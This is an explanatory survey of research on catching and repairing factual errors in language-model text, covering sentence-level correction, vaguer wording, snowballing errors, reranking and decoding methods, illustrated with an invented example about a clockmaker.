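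Benchmarks can make this step look easier than it is. Pavlíček and colleagues cite an analysis of one dataset in which the web evidence for most false claims included material from the fact-check itself, so a judge could copy the fact-checker's conclusion. But a sentence that a model has just written about an obscure clockmaker is unlikely to have a published fact-check.

Developers can reduce these risks by preferring original records, comparing publication dates, and counting copied pages only once. They can also save the passage used for each verdict so readers can inspect it. None of the experiments described here measured how many errors these precautions would prevent.

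## What happens to a sentence that fails, and does fixing it at once help?

Suppose the program has flagged "Ellen Tarrant built the Aldersby town clock in 1887" and found a reliable page that dates the clock to 1889. The next questions are what to do about the year and whether to do it before the model writes another sentence or after it finishes the answer.

### Five ways to treat one wrong date

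| Choice | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Correct the date | Ellen Tarrant built the Aldersby town clock in 1889. |
| Delete the claim | Ellen Tarrant built the Aldersby town clock. |
| Make it less specific | Ellen Tarrant built the Aldersby town clock in the late 1880s. |
| Attach a warning | Ellen Tarrant built the Aldersby town clock in 1887 (not confirmed). |
| Decline to answer | I don't have reliable information about Ellen Tarrant. |

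A correction keeps the most information, but it needs evidence that contains the right answer. Without the page, "1889" would just be another guess. Evidence on a different subject can also mislead the model. In one failed repair reported by Varshney and colleagues, the original sentence called Harry S. Kennedy the 35th US president. The model changed the name to John F. Kennedy, which made the sentence true but useless in an article about Harry.

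Deleting the date can't introduce a new error, but the reader no longer learns roughly how old the clock is. Replacing it with "the late 1880s" still gives an approximate age and is true of both 1887 and 1889. But if the clock dated from 1902, the vaguer sentence would still be false, and readers might find the mistake harder to spot.

A warning makes more sense for a claim that the program could neither confirm nor refute, such as Tarrant's date of death, than for a year that is probably wrong. Declining to answer loses little if the user asked only when Tarrant built the clock, but if the user asked for a biography, it discards everything the model got right.

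Repairs can also change the meaning of unedited text. If the draft went on to say that Tarrant "died three years later", changing 1887 to 1889 would also move her death from 1890 to 1892, which nobody has checked.

### Vaguer wording compared with deletion

Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, tested a method called Selective Abstraction. The model writes an answer, splits it into claims and states its confidence in each one. For each claim below a threshold, it writes progressively less specific versions, ending with no claim at all, and rates those too. The program keeps the most specific version that scores above the threshold. The model then rewrites the selected claims as prose.

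For the clock, the model might give 40% to "in 1887", 75% to "in the late 1880s" and 97% to "in the nineteenth century". The reader gets "in the late 1880s" if the threshold is 70% and "in the nineteenth century" if it is 90%.

A vaguer claim is always at least as likely to be true as the specific one it replaces, so a lower error rate alone would prove little. The researchers therefore also measured how much information each answer kept. They used Wikidata, a public database, to count how many people or things fit a claim:

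$I(c) = 1 - \frac{\log N_c}{\log N}$

$N$ is the number of entries of the relevant kind, such as people, and $N_c$ is the number that fit the claim. Of about 12.35 million people in Wikidata, 20,313 were born in London, so "born in London" scores 0.39. "Born in England" fits 135,340 people and scores 0.28. Changing London to England therefore keeps a little over 70% of the information that deleting the birthplace would lose.

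The tests used five models that reason before answering, including GPT-5.2, on 183 biographies and 76 prompts from LongFact, a set of questions that call for long factual answers. An automated checker looked for support on Wikipedia. The researchers plotted each method's error rate against how much information it kept and measured the area under the curve, where lower is better. Vaguer wording reduced the area by an average of 21% on the biographies and 13% on LongFact compared with deletion. For GPT-5.2, the reductions were 36% and 11%.

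Selective Abstraction did only 7% and 8% better on average than a simpler method in which the model rewrites each doubtful claim without a series of alternatives. Telling the model from the start to be only as specific as its confidence allowed worked less well. When the answers kept the same amount of information, their error rates were 12 points higher on the biographies and 10 points higher on LongFact than with Selective Abstraction.

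Human and language-model judges generally preferred the edited answers to the originals, though how strongly depended on the model. But Selective Abstraction doesn't include a search, so if a model assigns high confidence to the claim that Tarrant built the clock in 1887, the wrong year stays. The method therefore seems best suited to claims that a search could not confirm or refute.

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, found a much smaller advantage for vaguer wording. They had GPT-5.4 answer all 2,280 LongFact prompts and extracted 11,705 claims. A program scored how well the evidence supported each claim, then kept it, replaced it with one vaguer version or removed it.

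| Policy | Claims kept | Unsupported claims kept | Usefulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the answers unchanged | 11,705 | About 900 | 0.846 |
| Decline doubtful answers entirely | 7,365 | About 130 | 0.607 |
| Delete doubtful claims | 10,823 | About 130 | 0.902 |
| Make doubtful claims vaguer, or delete them | 11,085 | About 150 | 0.913 |

The usefulness score is an average of points given to each claim: 1 if it is supported, 0.6 if it was made vaguer and is supported, 0 if it was deleted, and −1 if it is unsupported. Withholding whole answers did worse than changing nothing, because it removed more than a third of the claims.

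The gain over deletion is small because the program rarely used the vaguer wording. Deletion removed 882 claims. The published totals imply that the last policy made only about 260 of these vaguer and deleted the other 620 or so. When more than nine in ten claims are supported, the choice between the two policies affects few of them.

The choice of thresholds made a bigger difference. With fixed thresholds instead of ones chosen on separate data, the last policy scored 0.852, barely better than leaving the answers unchanged.

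### Training a model to correct or retract

The methods above edit a model's text without changing the model. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) instead trained Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to respond when a probe flags one of its claims.

One probe finds the words that make a checkable claim, and a second estimates whether the claim is a hallucination. If the second probe's score is high enough, the system uses a separate prompt to have the model maintain, retract or correct the claim. Retracting means marking a particular detail as unreliable, while correcting also requires the right detail, which the model must supply from memory because the system doesn't run a search.

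The researchers trained the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards better responses. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro to check every response with web searches would have cost an estimated $344,000 for the first 300 training steps. Instead, they had Gemini label a smaller set of examples and trained two more probes to reproduce its labels. Computing the rewards then cost about $3,800. These probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, which makes it harder for the model in training to learn to fool them.

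With the probes running, the trained model produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original. In this test the model wrote 32 versions of each response, and the reward probes helped choose one.

Many errors still got through. The probes flagged 56% of the trained model's hallucinations. The model corrected 22% of those, retracted 36%, and handled the remaining 42% badly. Out of every 100 hallucinations, it therefore corrected about 12 and retracted about 20.

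Without the repairs, the trained model's answers contained 63.4 checkable claims on average, almost the same as the original model's 63.6, so the training didn't work by making the model say less. Scores on most standard benchmarks barely moved. Gemini graded both the training examples and the final results, so the evaluation could miss errors that Gemini makes consistently. The researchers checked some of its labels by hand to reduce this risk.

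### Do false sentences cause more false sentences?

If a wrong date makes the next sentence more likely to be wrong, a program should fix the date immediately. Varshney and colleagues looked for this pattern in the articles they had labelled by hand. They found that the next sentence was usually correct if all the earlier ones were, but false more often than not if at least one earlier sentence was false.

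Differences in topic could produce the same pattern. Imagine that half the articles are on easy topics, where each sentence has a 10% chance of being false, and half are on hard topics, where the chance is 70%. Suppose that no sentence affects any other. If the first sentence is false, the article is probably on a hard topic, and the second sentence is false 62.5% of the time, compared with 25% after a correct first sentence. Repairing the first sentence would not make the second any more likely to be true, even though the two errors are correlated.

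Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested the idea more directly. They wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions: whether a number is prime, whether a senator from a given state attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. ChatGPT and GPT-4 nearly always answered "yes" or "no" first and then explained. ChatGPT got 60% of the questions wrong and GPT-4 got 83% wrong.

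In one case, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime and supported this by claiming that 13 × 745 = 9677. When the researchers asked in a new conversation whether 13 is a factor of 9677, it correctly said no. Across the three sets, ChatGPT recognised an average of 67% of its own false supporting claims when they were presented separately, and GPT-4 recognised 87%. This suggests that the models made many of these claims to fit the answer they had already given, even though they could have got the facts right.

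The test probably overstates this somewhat. Every supporting claim was false, so the right reply about the false detail was always "no", and a model that tended to say no would do well. The questions also take several steps to work out, but the models committed to an answer in the first word. Someone writing about Tarrant's clock doesn't normally start with a verdict and then have to defend it.

Two papers from 2026 describe more direct tests. *From Architecture to Output* reports that in answers about obscure subjects, replacing the first error halved the number of later errors.

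*From Architecture to Output* (2026) reports that, in three models, replacing an early error had the same effect whether the replacement was true or false. So an early error does affect later text, but the benefit of replacing it may not come from the truth of the replacement. The models could rarely answer these questions correctly, which would explain why many errors remained even after a true replacement.

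*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) also attributes snowballing to the way a model builds on its own earlier text, and finds that the effect gets stronger as models get larger. A larger model may make fewer initial errors, but each one could cause more errors in the rest of the answer.

### EVER compared with editing afterwards

EVER, the 2023 system from Kang and colleagues, repairs each sentence before the model writes the next. If a detail is false, the model changes it to match the evidence. If there isn't enough information to verify a detail, the model rewrites the whole sentence, using feedback on which detail failed. EVER repeats the repair if the evidence still contradicts the new sentence. If a detail remains unsupported, EVER adds its "not sure" warning to a long answer or declines to give a short one.

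One round of repair was usually enough. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the FActScore on the 183 biographies stayed between 93.8% and 95.2% whether EVER was limited to one round or allowed up to four.

The researchers compared EVER with two systems that edit a finished answer. RARR searches for evidence and revises whatever the evidence doesn't support. Chain-of-Verification has the model write questions about its own draft, answer them separately and revise the draft without a search.

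| Model | Search | Editing afterwards | EVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Yes | 74.3% (RARR) | 94.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | Yes | 41.5% (RARR) | 79.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | Yes | 37.8% (RARR) | 76.9% |
| Llama 65B | No | 71.4% (Chain-of-Verification) | 72.9% |

EVER's lead over RARR is weaker evidence for immediate repair than it looks, because the two systems differ in more than timing. They retrieve evidence differently, and RARR tries to preserve the original text, while EVER rewrites whole sentences. RARR raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score only slightly above that of the unedited answers, from 71.8% to 74.3%, so a better editor might have closed much of the gap without acting any earlier.

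Without a search, EVER's lead over Chain-of-Verification was only 1.5 points. Kang and colleagues took Chain-of-Verification's score from an earlier paper instead of running the system themselves, so even this difference may not come from when the errors are fixed.

On 500 multi-hop questions from HotpotQA, EVER got 42.3% exactly right when it searched for evidence, compared with 40.3% for CRITIC, which corrects the whole chain of reasoning at once. As before, the comparison score came from another paper.

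The researchers examined 300 of the "not enough information" verdicts by hand. In 65% of cases, the evidence didn't mention the detail. Another 15% needed a further inference, such as deciding whether a boxer with a high world ranking counted as one of the most dominant champions in his weight class. In 9%, the claim was a matter of opinion, such as whether a footballer had left "a lasting impact". The other 11% were mistakes, because the evidence did support or contradict the claim. Most of the warnings were therefore reasonable, but a warning about a matter of opinion doesn't help readers much in judging whether the facts are right.

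EVER declined fewer questions than a model that was only told to say when it didn't know. On trivia questions with Google results, GPT-3.5 Turbo declined 10% under that instruction and got 81.3% of the rest right. With EVER, it declined 4% and got 84.9% right.

EVER was slow, but RARR, which edits the text after it is written, was slower. EVER took an average of 142 seconds per biography when it searched only to check sentences, and 115 seconds when the model also had search results before it started writing. RARR took 211 seconds. EVER saves some time by checking the details in a sentence in parallel.

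The repaired text can also serve as training data. Kang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to prefer EVER's biographies to its own unedited ones, and the model's FActScore without any checking rose from 36.8% to as much as 53.9%. Training on answers written with search results but without EVER raised it to 50.2%.

### Streaming-VR and the cost of rewriting

Ko, Baek and Hwang (2025) compared the two schedules in *Efficient Real-time Refinement of Language Model Text Generation*, using the same models for both. Their system, Streaming-VR, checks each sentence and rewrites it if it fails, while Full-VR rewrites the whole answer if any sentence fails. A small model trained on true sentences and altered false ones checks the sentences, and GPT-4o does most of the rewriting. Neither model runs a new search.

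Streaming-VR and Full-VR produced answers of almost identical quality. On ASQA, the set of ambiguous questions also used to test FLARE, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy score rose from 23.7 to 29.4 with either method. Streaming-VR used about 40% fewer tokens for its rewrites on ASQA and 32% fewer on a second dataset, QuoteSum. In a timing test with Llama as the rewriting model, repairs took 3.07 seconds per answer with Streaming-VR and 5.98 seconds with Full-VR.

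This provides little evidence about snowballing, because the original model never wrote a new sentence after seeing a corrected one. The researchers instead split finished answers into sentences and ran these through the system in order. The savings also come from leaving correct sentences alone, which a program could do just as well after the answer is complete.

Ko and colleagues offer some evidence that errors cluster. Among answers with at least one false sentence, 26% on ASQA and 49% on QuoteSum were "derailed", meaning that every sentence from the first error to the end was false. But an answer whose only error is in its last sentence appears to meet that definition too, and a hard question could make every sentence false without one error causing another. The checking model was also trained only on examples where all the earlier sentences were true, so it may be less reliable after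 an error.

Rewriting made good answers worse. GPT-4o's own answers on ASQA scored 34.8 without repairs, 29.6 with Full-VR and 29.4 with Streaming-VR. Ko and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o was over-correcting. When Llama 3.1 8B did all three jobs itself, its score fell from 23.7 to 23.3. The choice of rewriting model mattered more than whether it rewrote sentence by sentence.

Sentence-by-sentence repair can also make an answer awkward. On a question about whom Sam marries in the television drama *Foyle's War*, Streaming-VR fixed every factual error in the draft, including the name of the broadcaster, which Full-VR got wrong. But its answer said twice that Sam marries Adam Wainwright, a former Bletchley Park codebreaker. Full-VR's answer read more smoothly because GPT-4o had written it from scratch.

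### What happens when the model sees the repair

Prasad and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of immediate repair. One version of their system put each repair into the answer before the model continued, which reduced hallucinations by 58%. Another version saved the repairs separately, so the model continued from the unrepaired text, and this reduced hallucinations by 31%.

The researchers split the 58% into three parts. For every 100 hallucinations by the original model, training alone prevented 10, and the repairs themselves resolved another 13. The largest part, 35, came from how the repairs affected the text that followed. Even the untrained model improved by about as much as the 31% version when the system put its repairs into the text.

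This is the strongest evidence here for fixing a sentence at once, but the model may have avoided those later errors for a reason other than having the right facts to build on. The repairs are worded as open admissions of mistakes, and several admissions in its own answer may make a model more careful in general. Prasad and colleagues favour this explanation, and the number of checkable claims per answer did fall, from 63.6 to 59.1. That 7% drop is too small to account for the whole improvement. Still, a system that silently changes 1887 to 1889 might not get the same benefit.

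In rare cases, repeated or severe repairs to the text made it so unlike what the model normally writes that the rest of the answer broke down.

*The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) reports a related experiment in which several models worked in sequence, each building on the previous one's output. Checks between the stages reduced the share of hallucinations that survived by 42.2 percentage points compared with the same checks at the end. Over four stages, GPT-4o's ability to detect the errors fell by 21.1 points, because later stages turned checkable facts into general conclusions. For instance, a wrong date for Tarrant's clock might become a claim that Aldersby modernised earlier than its neighbours, which gives a checker no date to look up.

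The early checks lowered the output's internal consistency score from 4.44 to 3.93. An error usually has less time to become hidden within one answer than across four separate stages, so the gain from checking between sentences may well be smaller.

### Models that reason before they answer

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before the visible answer and can correct mistakes there. This could make it less important to repair the answer one sentence at a time.

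Zhang and colleagues tested an early version of the idea by adding "Let's think step by step" to their questions, which meant the models no longer had to commit to an answer in the first word. ChatGPT's error rate fell from 60% to 9%, and GPT-4's fell from 83% to 4%. Snowballing didn't disappear, though. In about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers, its reasoning still included a false claim that it could recognise as false when asked separately.

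*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) describes a test of whether newer models can recover from such mistakes. Another language model invents a plausible but false mathematical statement, and the researchers insert it into the tested model's reasoning as if that model had written it. A model that notices the false statement and still solves the task has kept the error from snowballing without outside help.

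Models that reason before answering still need repairs. All five models in the Selective Abstraction tests reason first, and they still made claims that were worth making vaguer, but those repairs came after the answer was complete. The tests of EVER, Streaming-VR and *Features as Rewards* all used models that answer without a long hidden draft, so they can't show how much a reasoning model would gain from having each sentence fixed before it writes the next. It might work better to check the claims in a reasoning model's draft and give it the evidence before it begins the visible answer.

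## Can the system choose the best of several candidate sentences?

A system can have the model write several versions of a sentence without waiting for one to fail, then score each version and keep the best, which engineers call reranking. Suppose an answer about Ellen Tarrant has one sentence so far. The program has the model write six possible second sentences, scores each for factual consistency, adds the highest-scoring one to the answer and discards the rest. The model then writes six candidates for the third sentence, with the chosen second sentence in its input.

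### Choosing sentences or whole answers

A simpler method, called best-of-N, has the model write N complete answers and returns the one with the highest score. It selects or rejects each answer as a whole, even if only one of its ten sentences is bad.

If an answer needs ten sentences and each sentence the model writes has an 80% chance of being correct, whatever came before it, the whole answer has an 11% chance of containing no errors. Generating six complete answers gives a 49% chance that at least one has no errors. Generating six candidates for each sentence and keeping the best one raises the chance of an error-free answer to over 99.9%, if the scorer can always recognise a correct sentence. Both methods generate 60 sentences. Real systems do much worse than this because candidates tend to share errors and scorers make mistakes.

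Choosing one sentence at a time can also commit the program to one that leads into a subject the model has little information about. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial answers, called beams. *LEDOM* (2025) describes a version that works on whole steps of reasoning. The model generates $n$ possible next steps for each of $k$ beams, and the program scores all $n \times k$ results and keeps the best $k$.

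Ordinary beam search works on tokens and keeps the most probable sequences, so it does not filter out errors the model is confident in. *CLOSE* (2026) reports a test in which a model described 500 photographs. Switching to ordinary beam search raised the share of descriptions that mentioned an object not in the picture from 50.0% to 53.8%. Keeping several candidates therefore helps only if they are ranked by a better score than probability.

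### Comparing candidates with a supplied document

Sridhar and Visser (2022), in *Improved Beam Search for Hallucination Mitigation in Abstractive Summarization*, took the score from the document that the model was summarising. They used BART, a small model trained to summarise news, and an entailment model to compare the summary with the article. Entailment models need complete sentences. Before scoring a possible next word, the program therefore has BART finish the summary quickly, always taking the most probable word. It then scores the word as

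$P = (1 - \alpha) \, P_{model} + \alpha \, P_{entail}$

where $P_{model}$ is BART's probability for the word, $P_{entail}$ is the probability that the article implies the finished summary, and $\alpha$ sets how much the check counts.

One article was about a car accident involving the tennis player Venus Williams, which led to the death of a 78-year-old man. With $\alpha = 0$, all five beams contained the false claim that Williams had died, in slightly different words, so choosing among the finished summaries could not have helped. With $\alpha = 0.2$, none of the beams contained this claim.

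Four people rated summaries of 50 articles for faithfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. The new method averaged 3.48, slightly higher than ordinary beam search at 3.37. Results on automatic measures were mixed for XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-line summaries. On longer summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, ordinary beam search scored better on all four measures. Sridhar and Visser argue that these measures are unreliable.

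*Synchronous Faithfulness Monitoring for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2024) describes SynCheck, a detector that combines supplied documents with signals from inside the model. It uses token probabilities, entropy, hidden states and an entailment score. It also compares the model's token probabilities with and without the documents in its input. If they are nearly the same, the model is probably writing from memory. A small neural network turns these signals into one score per sentence. Averaged over six tasks, SynCheck's AUROC was 0.83 for Llama 2 7B and 0.87 for Mistral 7B. Using FLARE's lowest token probability as the score gave 0.62 for both models.

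A search procedure called faithfulness-oriented decoding then uses the score:

1. The model writes normally until a sentence scores below 0.7, and the program deletes that sentence.
2. The model writes three candidates to replace it, and the program discards any that score below 0.85.
3. The program keeps up to two partial answers, those with the highest average score, and has the model write three continuations of each.
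4. The search ends when one of the answers is complete or when no candidate passes.

In one answer about Blanca Errázuriz, a Chilean socialite, SynCheck gave a score of 0.95 to a sentence identifying her. It gave 0.03 to the next sentence, which described her husband as 15 years her senior. The procedure would keep the first sentence and start its search from there.

Wu and colleagues compared choosing the best candidate sentence with choosing the best of six complete answers, using the same detector for both. The table shows the number of claims per answer and the percentage of claims that the documents support.

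| Method | Llama 2 7B: supported | Llama 2 7B: claims | Mistral 7B: supported | Mistral 7B: claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary answer | 61% | 9.8 | 62% | 9.7 |
| Best of six whole answers | 60% | 11.0 | 60% | 10.6 |
| Stop before the first weak sentence | 68% | 5.3 | 69% | 5.2 |
| Stop, then search | 70% | 6.3 | 67% | 8.1 |

Choosing among whole answers helped with questions, news summaries and descriptions of businesses, but made all three sets of biographies less faithful. The comparison is somewhat unfair to this method, because the ordinary answer always used the most probable token, while the six candidates included randomly chosen tokens that may have made them worse to begin with.

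Much of the improvement comes from stopping early. With Mistral, ending the answer before the first weak sentence gave a higher share of supported claims than the full search, which mainly recovers some of the content lost by stopping. A rough estimate from multiplying the averages is that the full procedure removed about half of Llama's unsupported claims and a quarter of its supported ones. For Mistral, it removed about a quarter of the unsupported claims and a tenth of the supported ones. Shorter answers don't explain the whole gain, though. When Wu and colleagues cut Llama's answers to the same number of sentences, those from the search were still more faithful than the ordinary ones.

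### Choosing what the candidates agree on

Without a document, a program can use the agreement between samples, which SelfCheckGPT treats as a confidence score. Malon and Zhu (2024), in *Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses*, turned this into a way of writing called Sample & Select. The model samples several versions of the next sentence, and the program keeps the one whose tokens appear most often in the others. For candidate $s_i$ the score is

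$S(s_i) = \frac{1}{|s_i|} \sum_{w \in s_i} \sum_{j \neq i} [w \in s_j]$

where $|s_i|$ is the number of tokens in the candidate and the bracket is 1 if token $w$ also appears in candidate $s_j$ and 0 if not.

Suppose the three candidates are "Tarrant built the clock in 1889", "Tarrant made the clock in 1889" and "Tarrant built the clock in 1887". If each word or year counts as one token, the first scores 10/6, or 1.67, and wins. The other two tie at 1.5, although only one of them has the right year. The score weights the difference between "built" and "made" the same as the difference between 1889 and 1887.

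Malon and Zhu tested Sample & Select on news summaries by Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, with 175 articles from each of two datasets. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, Llama scored 0.62 with Sample & Select and 0.47 with beam search on SummaC, which uses entailment to measure consistency with the article. A variant that sampled complete answers and picked sentences from them, without letting the model continue from the chosen ones, scored 0.51, losing more than half of the gain over beam search.

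On a second measure, QAFactEval, which checks answers to questions about the summary against the article, Sample & Select had almost no advantage over beam search for Llama on those articles. Beam search did better in the other three combinations of model and dataset. Human raters found 74.7% of the sentences from Sample & Select free of errors on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, against 69.0% for beam search, and 74.1% against 73.9% on XSum. Sample & Select scores candidates only by the model's agreement with itself and never compares them with the article, even though the article is in the model's input.

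Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Decoding*, also used agreement, but combined the samples instead of choosing one. The model first writes several complete answers. The program then builds one prompt for each, containing the question, that sampled answer and the question again. All the prompts run side by side, and at each step the program picks the token with the highest total log-probability:

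$\hat{y}_t = \arg\max_{y} \sum_{j} \log p(y \mid y_{<t}, [x; r_j; x])$

Here $x$ is the question, $r_j$ is sampled answer $j$, and $y_{<t}$ is the new answer so far, which all the prompts share.

Suppose two sampled answers date Tarrant's clock to 1889 and one dates it to 1887. With either of the first two in the prompt, the model might assign 70% to 1889 and 20% to 1887, while with the third it assigns 15% and 80%. Adding log-probabilities is the same as multiplying probabilities, so 1889 gets 0.074 and 1887 gets 0.032, and the new answer uses 1889. Unlike token overlap, this method can detect agreement between differently worded answers, because the model processes each sample before predicting the next token.

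Cheng and colleagues tested the method on six open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy in listing the achievements of computer scientists from 26.6% to 42.0%, but Llama 2 7B gained only 1.1 points. On LongFact, which calls for long answers, the method raised both the share and the number of correct facts for every model, so it didn't work by shortening the answers. Asking a model to pick the most consistent of several answers helped much less, partly because the model tended to choose whichever came first.

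Integrative Decoding did much worse in a later test by Chang, Cao and Lin (2025), reported in *Monitoring Decoding*. Across three models and four tasks, it beat ordinary decoding in only 3 of the 12 combinations. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Cheng's group had raised Llama 3 8B's share of truthful answers from 53.4% to 63.4%. In the new test, the share fell from 43.6% to 41.9%. Chang and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, and two of their four tasks had short answers, which give Integrative Decoding less to combine. They also describe it as sensitive to the sampling temperature, a setting that makes improbable tokens more or less likely. But Cheng's group found gains at every temperature they tried, so the disagreement remains unexplained.

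### Scores from a larger model or from hidden states

Chang and colleagues' own method, Monitoring Decoding, gets its score from a larger model of the same family. After every few tokens, the program compares the probabilities that the two models give to the new text:

$r = \sum_s w_s \, \frac{p^*(y_s)}{p(y_s)}$

The larger model's probability for token $y_s$ is $p^*$, the smaller model's is $p$, and the weights $w_s$ are larger for earlier tokens. If the smaller model gives "1887" a probability of 60% and the larger model gives it 12%, the ratio is 0.2, which suggests that the smaller model is too confident. When the score is too low, the program goes back and tries the smaller model's most probable alternatives for each token, keeping the few paths with the best scores and leaving the rest of the text unchanged.

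Llama 2 7B's accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 64.8% to 72.1% when a 70-billion-parameter model monitored it. Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on grade-school maths problems rose from 60.9% to 79.9% with a 27-billion-parameter monitor. The main comparison leaves out the larger models answering alone, so it doesn't show whether the combination is better than the larger model. The method also can't correct an error that both models make, and Chang and colleagues suggest adding an outside source for such cases.

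*Token-Guard*, by Zhu, Rong and Luo (2026), relies mostly on the writing model's own hidden states. The score for a candidate token is

$F = 0.6 \, \cos(h, \bar{h}) + 0.4 \, p$

where $p$ is the token's probability and $\cos(h, \bar{h})$ measures how similar its hidden state is to the average hidden state of the text so far. The program removes tokens that score below 0.4 and groups the rest into segments. A segment's score combines its token scores (50%), how smoothly the hidden states change from one token to the next (30%) and how well the segment matches the supplied input (20%). The program accepts segments at 0.75 or above and discards those below 0.55. In between, it has the model rewrite the weakest token and its neighbours, up to three times. A final stage assembles segments into a complete answer, using a comparison with relevant knowledge sources as one of its weights, and returns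 "cannot answer" if the result is still too weak.

Zhu and colleagues tested Token-Guard on questions about supplied passages. In one passage, the American football player Frank Gore ran for 148 yards in the first half and scored on a 61-yard run. When asked how many yards Gore scored in that half, Token-Guard gave the expected answer, 61, while the other methods answered 148 or that the passage was insufficient. Averaged over seven sets of questions, Token-Guard raised Llama 3.1 8B's F1 score, which measures overlap with the reference answers, from 28 to 51. The best rival method reached 35. With Qwen3 8B, a newer model, the increase was smaller, from 44 to 54.

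Part of this improvement comes from the method's special prompt rather than from choosing better tokens. The prompt tells the model to rely on the input and sets the format of the answer. Without it, F1 fell from 56 to 44 in a test on two of the datasets. F1 measures matching words, so a tidier answer can score higher without being more truthful. Similarity to the earlier text seems better suited to catching a change of subject than a wrong year, since 1887 and 1889 fit equally well into a sentence about a clock.

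None of these six methods is built around a search for outside evidence. A program could instead use the verification step to score the candidates, but it would then have to check every one.

### Three kinds of diversity

Researchers often say that reranking needs diversity, but they use the word for three different things:

- The candidates differ, so at least one of them is likely to be correct.
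- Repeated samples differ when the model is guessing, so agreement between them is informative.
- The sentences of the finished answer differ, so the answer doesn't repeat itself.

Sridhar and Visser measured the variety of their candidates. If $b_i$ is the set of words in beam $i$ and there are $n$ beams, their measure is

$D = \frac{\sum_{i=0}^{n-2} |(b_i \cup b_{i+1}) - (b_i \cap b_{i+1})|}{n(n-1)/2}$

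The top line counts the words that appear in one of two neighbouring beams but not in both. Compared with ordinary beam search, the method raised the measure from 2.27 to about 2.5 on XSum but lowered it from 1.75 to about 1.0 on the CNN and Daily Mail articles. The program didn't use the measure to choose between beams. The measure also counts words rather than claims. The false reports of Williams's death differed in phrases such as "police say" and "according to reports", which raises the measure but doesn't provide a correct summary.

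The usual way to get more varied candidates is to let the model choose less probable tokens, but many of those are wrong. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) reports tests of 29 models at high temperature. Sampling methods that kept the set of allowed tokens small and stable lost little or no quality, but quality dropped severely with methods that allowed very improbable tokens.

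Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *REAL Sampling*, tried to allow variety only where it is safe. They started from top-p sampling, in which the model chooses at random from its most probable tokens, up to a total probability of $p$. A high $p$ works well at the start of a new sentence, which could go in many directions, but it is risky when the next word is the name of a film's screenwriter, because there are few right answers. The model's probabilities can be equally spread out in both cases.

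To tell them apart, the researchers compared models of different sizes. Larger models tend to become more certain about the screenwriter, but not about how the next sentence should begin. A small extra model learns these trends and estimates how uncertain an infinitely large model would be. The gap between that estimate and the current model's predicted uncertainty, $d$, then sets the limit:

$p = \exp(-d/T)$

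$T$ controls the overall balance between variety and accuracy. With $T = 2$, a gap of 0.2 gives a limit of 0.90 and a gap of 1.5 gives 0.47, so the model has far fewer choices where it is more uncertain than it should be.

In automatic tests on Pythia 6.9B, an open model from 2023, this method gave more factual text than ordinary top-p sampling at the same level of diversity. In the human evaluation, raters preferred the new text for factuality in 26% of comparisons and the old text in 20.5%, with ties in the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant. According to the paper, some diversity also comes from hallucination itself, for example when a model invents a different screenwriter each time.

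That is useful for the second purpose because it shows that the model is guessing. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) had Llama 3 8B answer reading-comprehension questions ten times each. But for about 12% of its hallucinations, all ten answers were identical, so Sample & Select would give such an answer the highest possible score.

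The researchers trained models on several differently worded versions of each correct answer, to make them less likely to repeat one fixed response. They then used semantic entropy to detect errors, setting the threshold so that 80% of correct answers passed. The share of hallucinations that passed fell from 33.7% to 19.0% on NQ-Open, a set of questions people had typed into Google, and from 30.3% to 22.4% on the reading-comprehension questions. Sampling the original models more randomly worked less well than the training.

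As a side effect, this training lowered Llama's accuracy on TriviaQA from 69% to 61%. A second version, which trained the model to prefer varied sets of answers over repetitive ones, left accuracy unchanged. When a question has several correct answers, a model that gives a different one each time can look as if it is guessing.

Varied samples don't guarantee a correct candidate. If a model that used to give 1887 ten times now gives six different wrong years, a program can use the disagreement as a signal to look the date up, but choosing any of the six still leaves an error in the answer.

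### A rule that penalises repetition

Choosing the most reliable sentence each time can lead to repetition, because a restatement of something true is also true. A program can avoid this by subtracting a penalty for similarity to the sentences it has already chosen:

$Score(s) = \lambda F(s) - (1 - \lambda) \max_{t \in T} Sim(s, t)$

$F(s)$ is the candidate's factual consistency, $T$ is the set of sentences already in the answer, $Sim$ measures how similar two sentences are, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between consistency and similarity. Every quantity ranges from 0 to 1 except the final score, which can be negative.

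Suppose the answer so far is "Ellen Tarrant built the Aldersby town clock in 1889." The scores below are invented.

| Candidate | $F$ | Highest $Sim$ | Score at $\lambda = 0.9$ | Score at $\lambda = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The town clock in Aldersby was built by Tarrant in 1889. | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.787 | 0.401 |
| The clock has four faces and strikes the hours. | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.730 | 0.490 |
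| Queen Victoria unveiled it. | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.260 | 0.180 |

At $\lambda = 0.9$ the program picks the repetition, and at 0.7 it picks the sentence about the clock's faces. But at 0.2 it would pick the sentence about Queen Victoria's visit, which is probably fictional, because that sentence has so little in common with the first one. It would be safer to remove candidates below a fixed level of factual consistency first and then apply the penalty to the rest.

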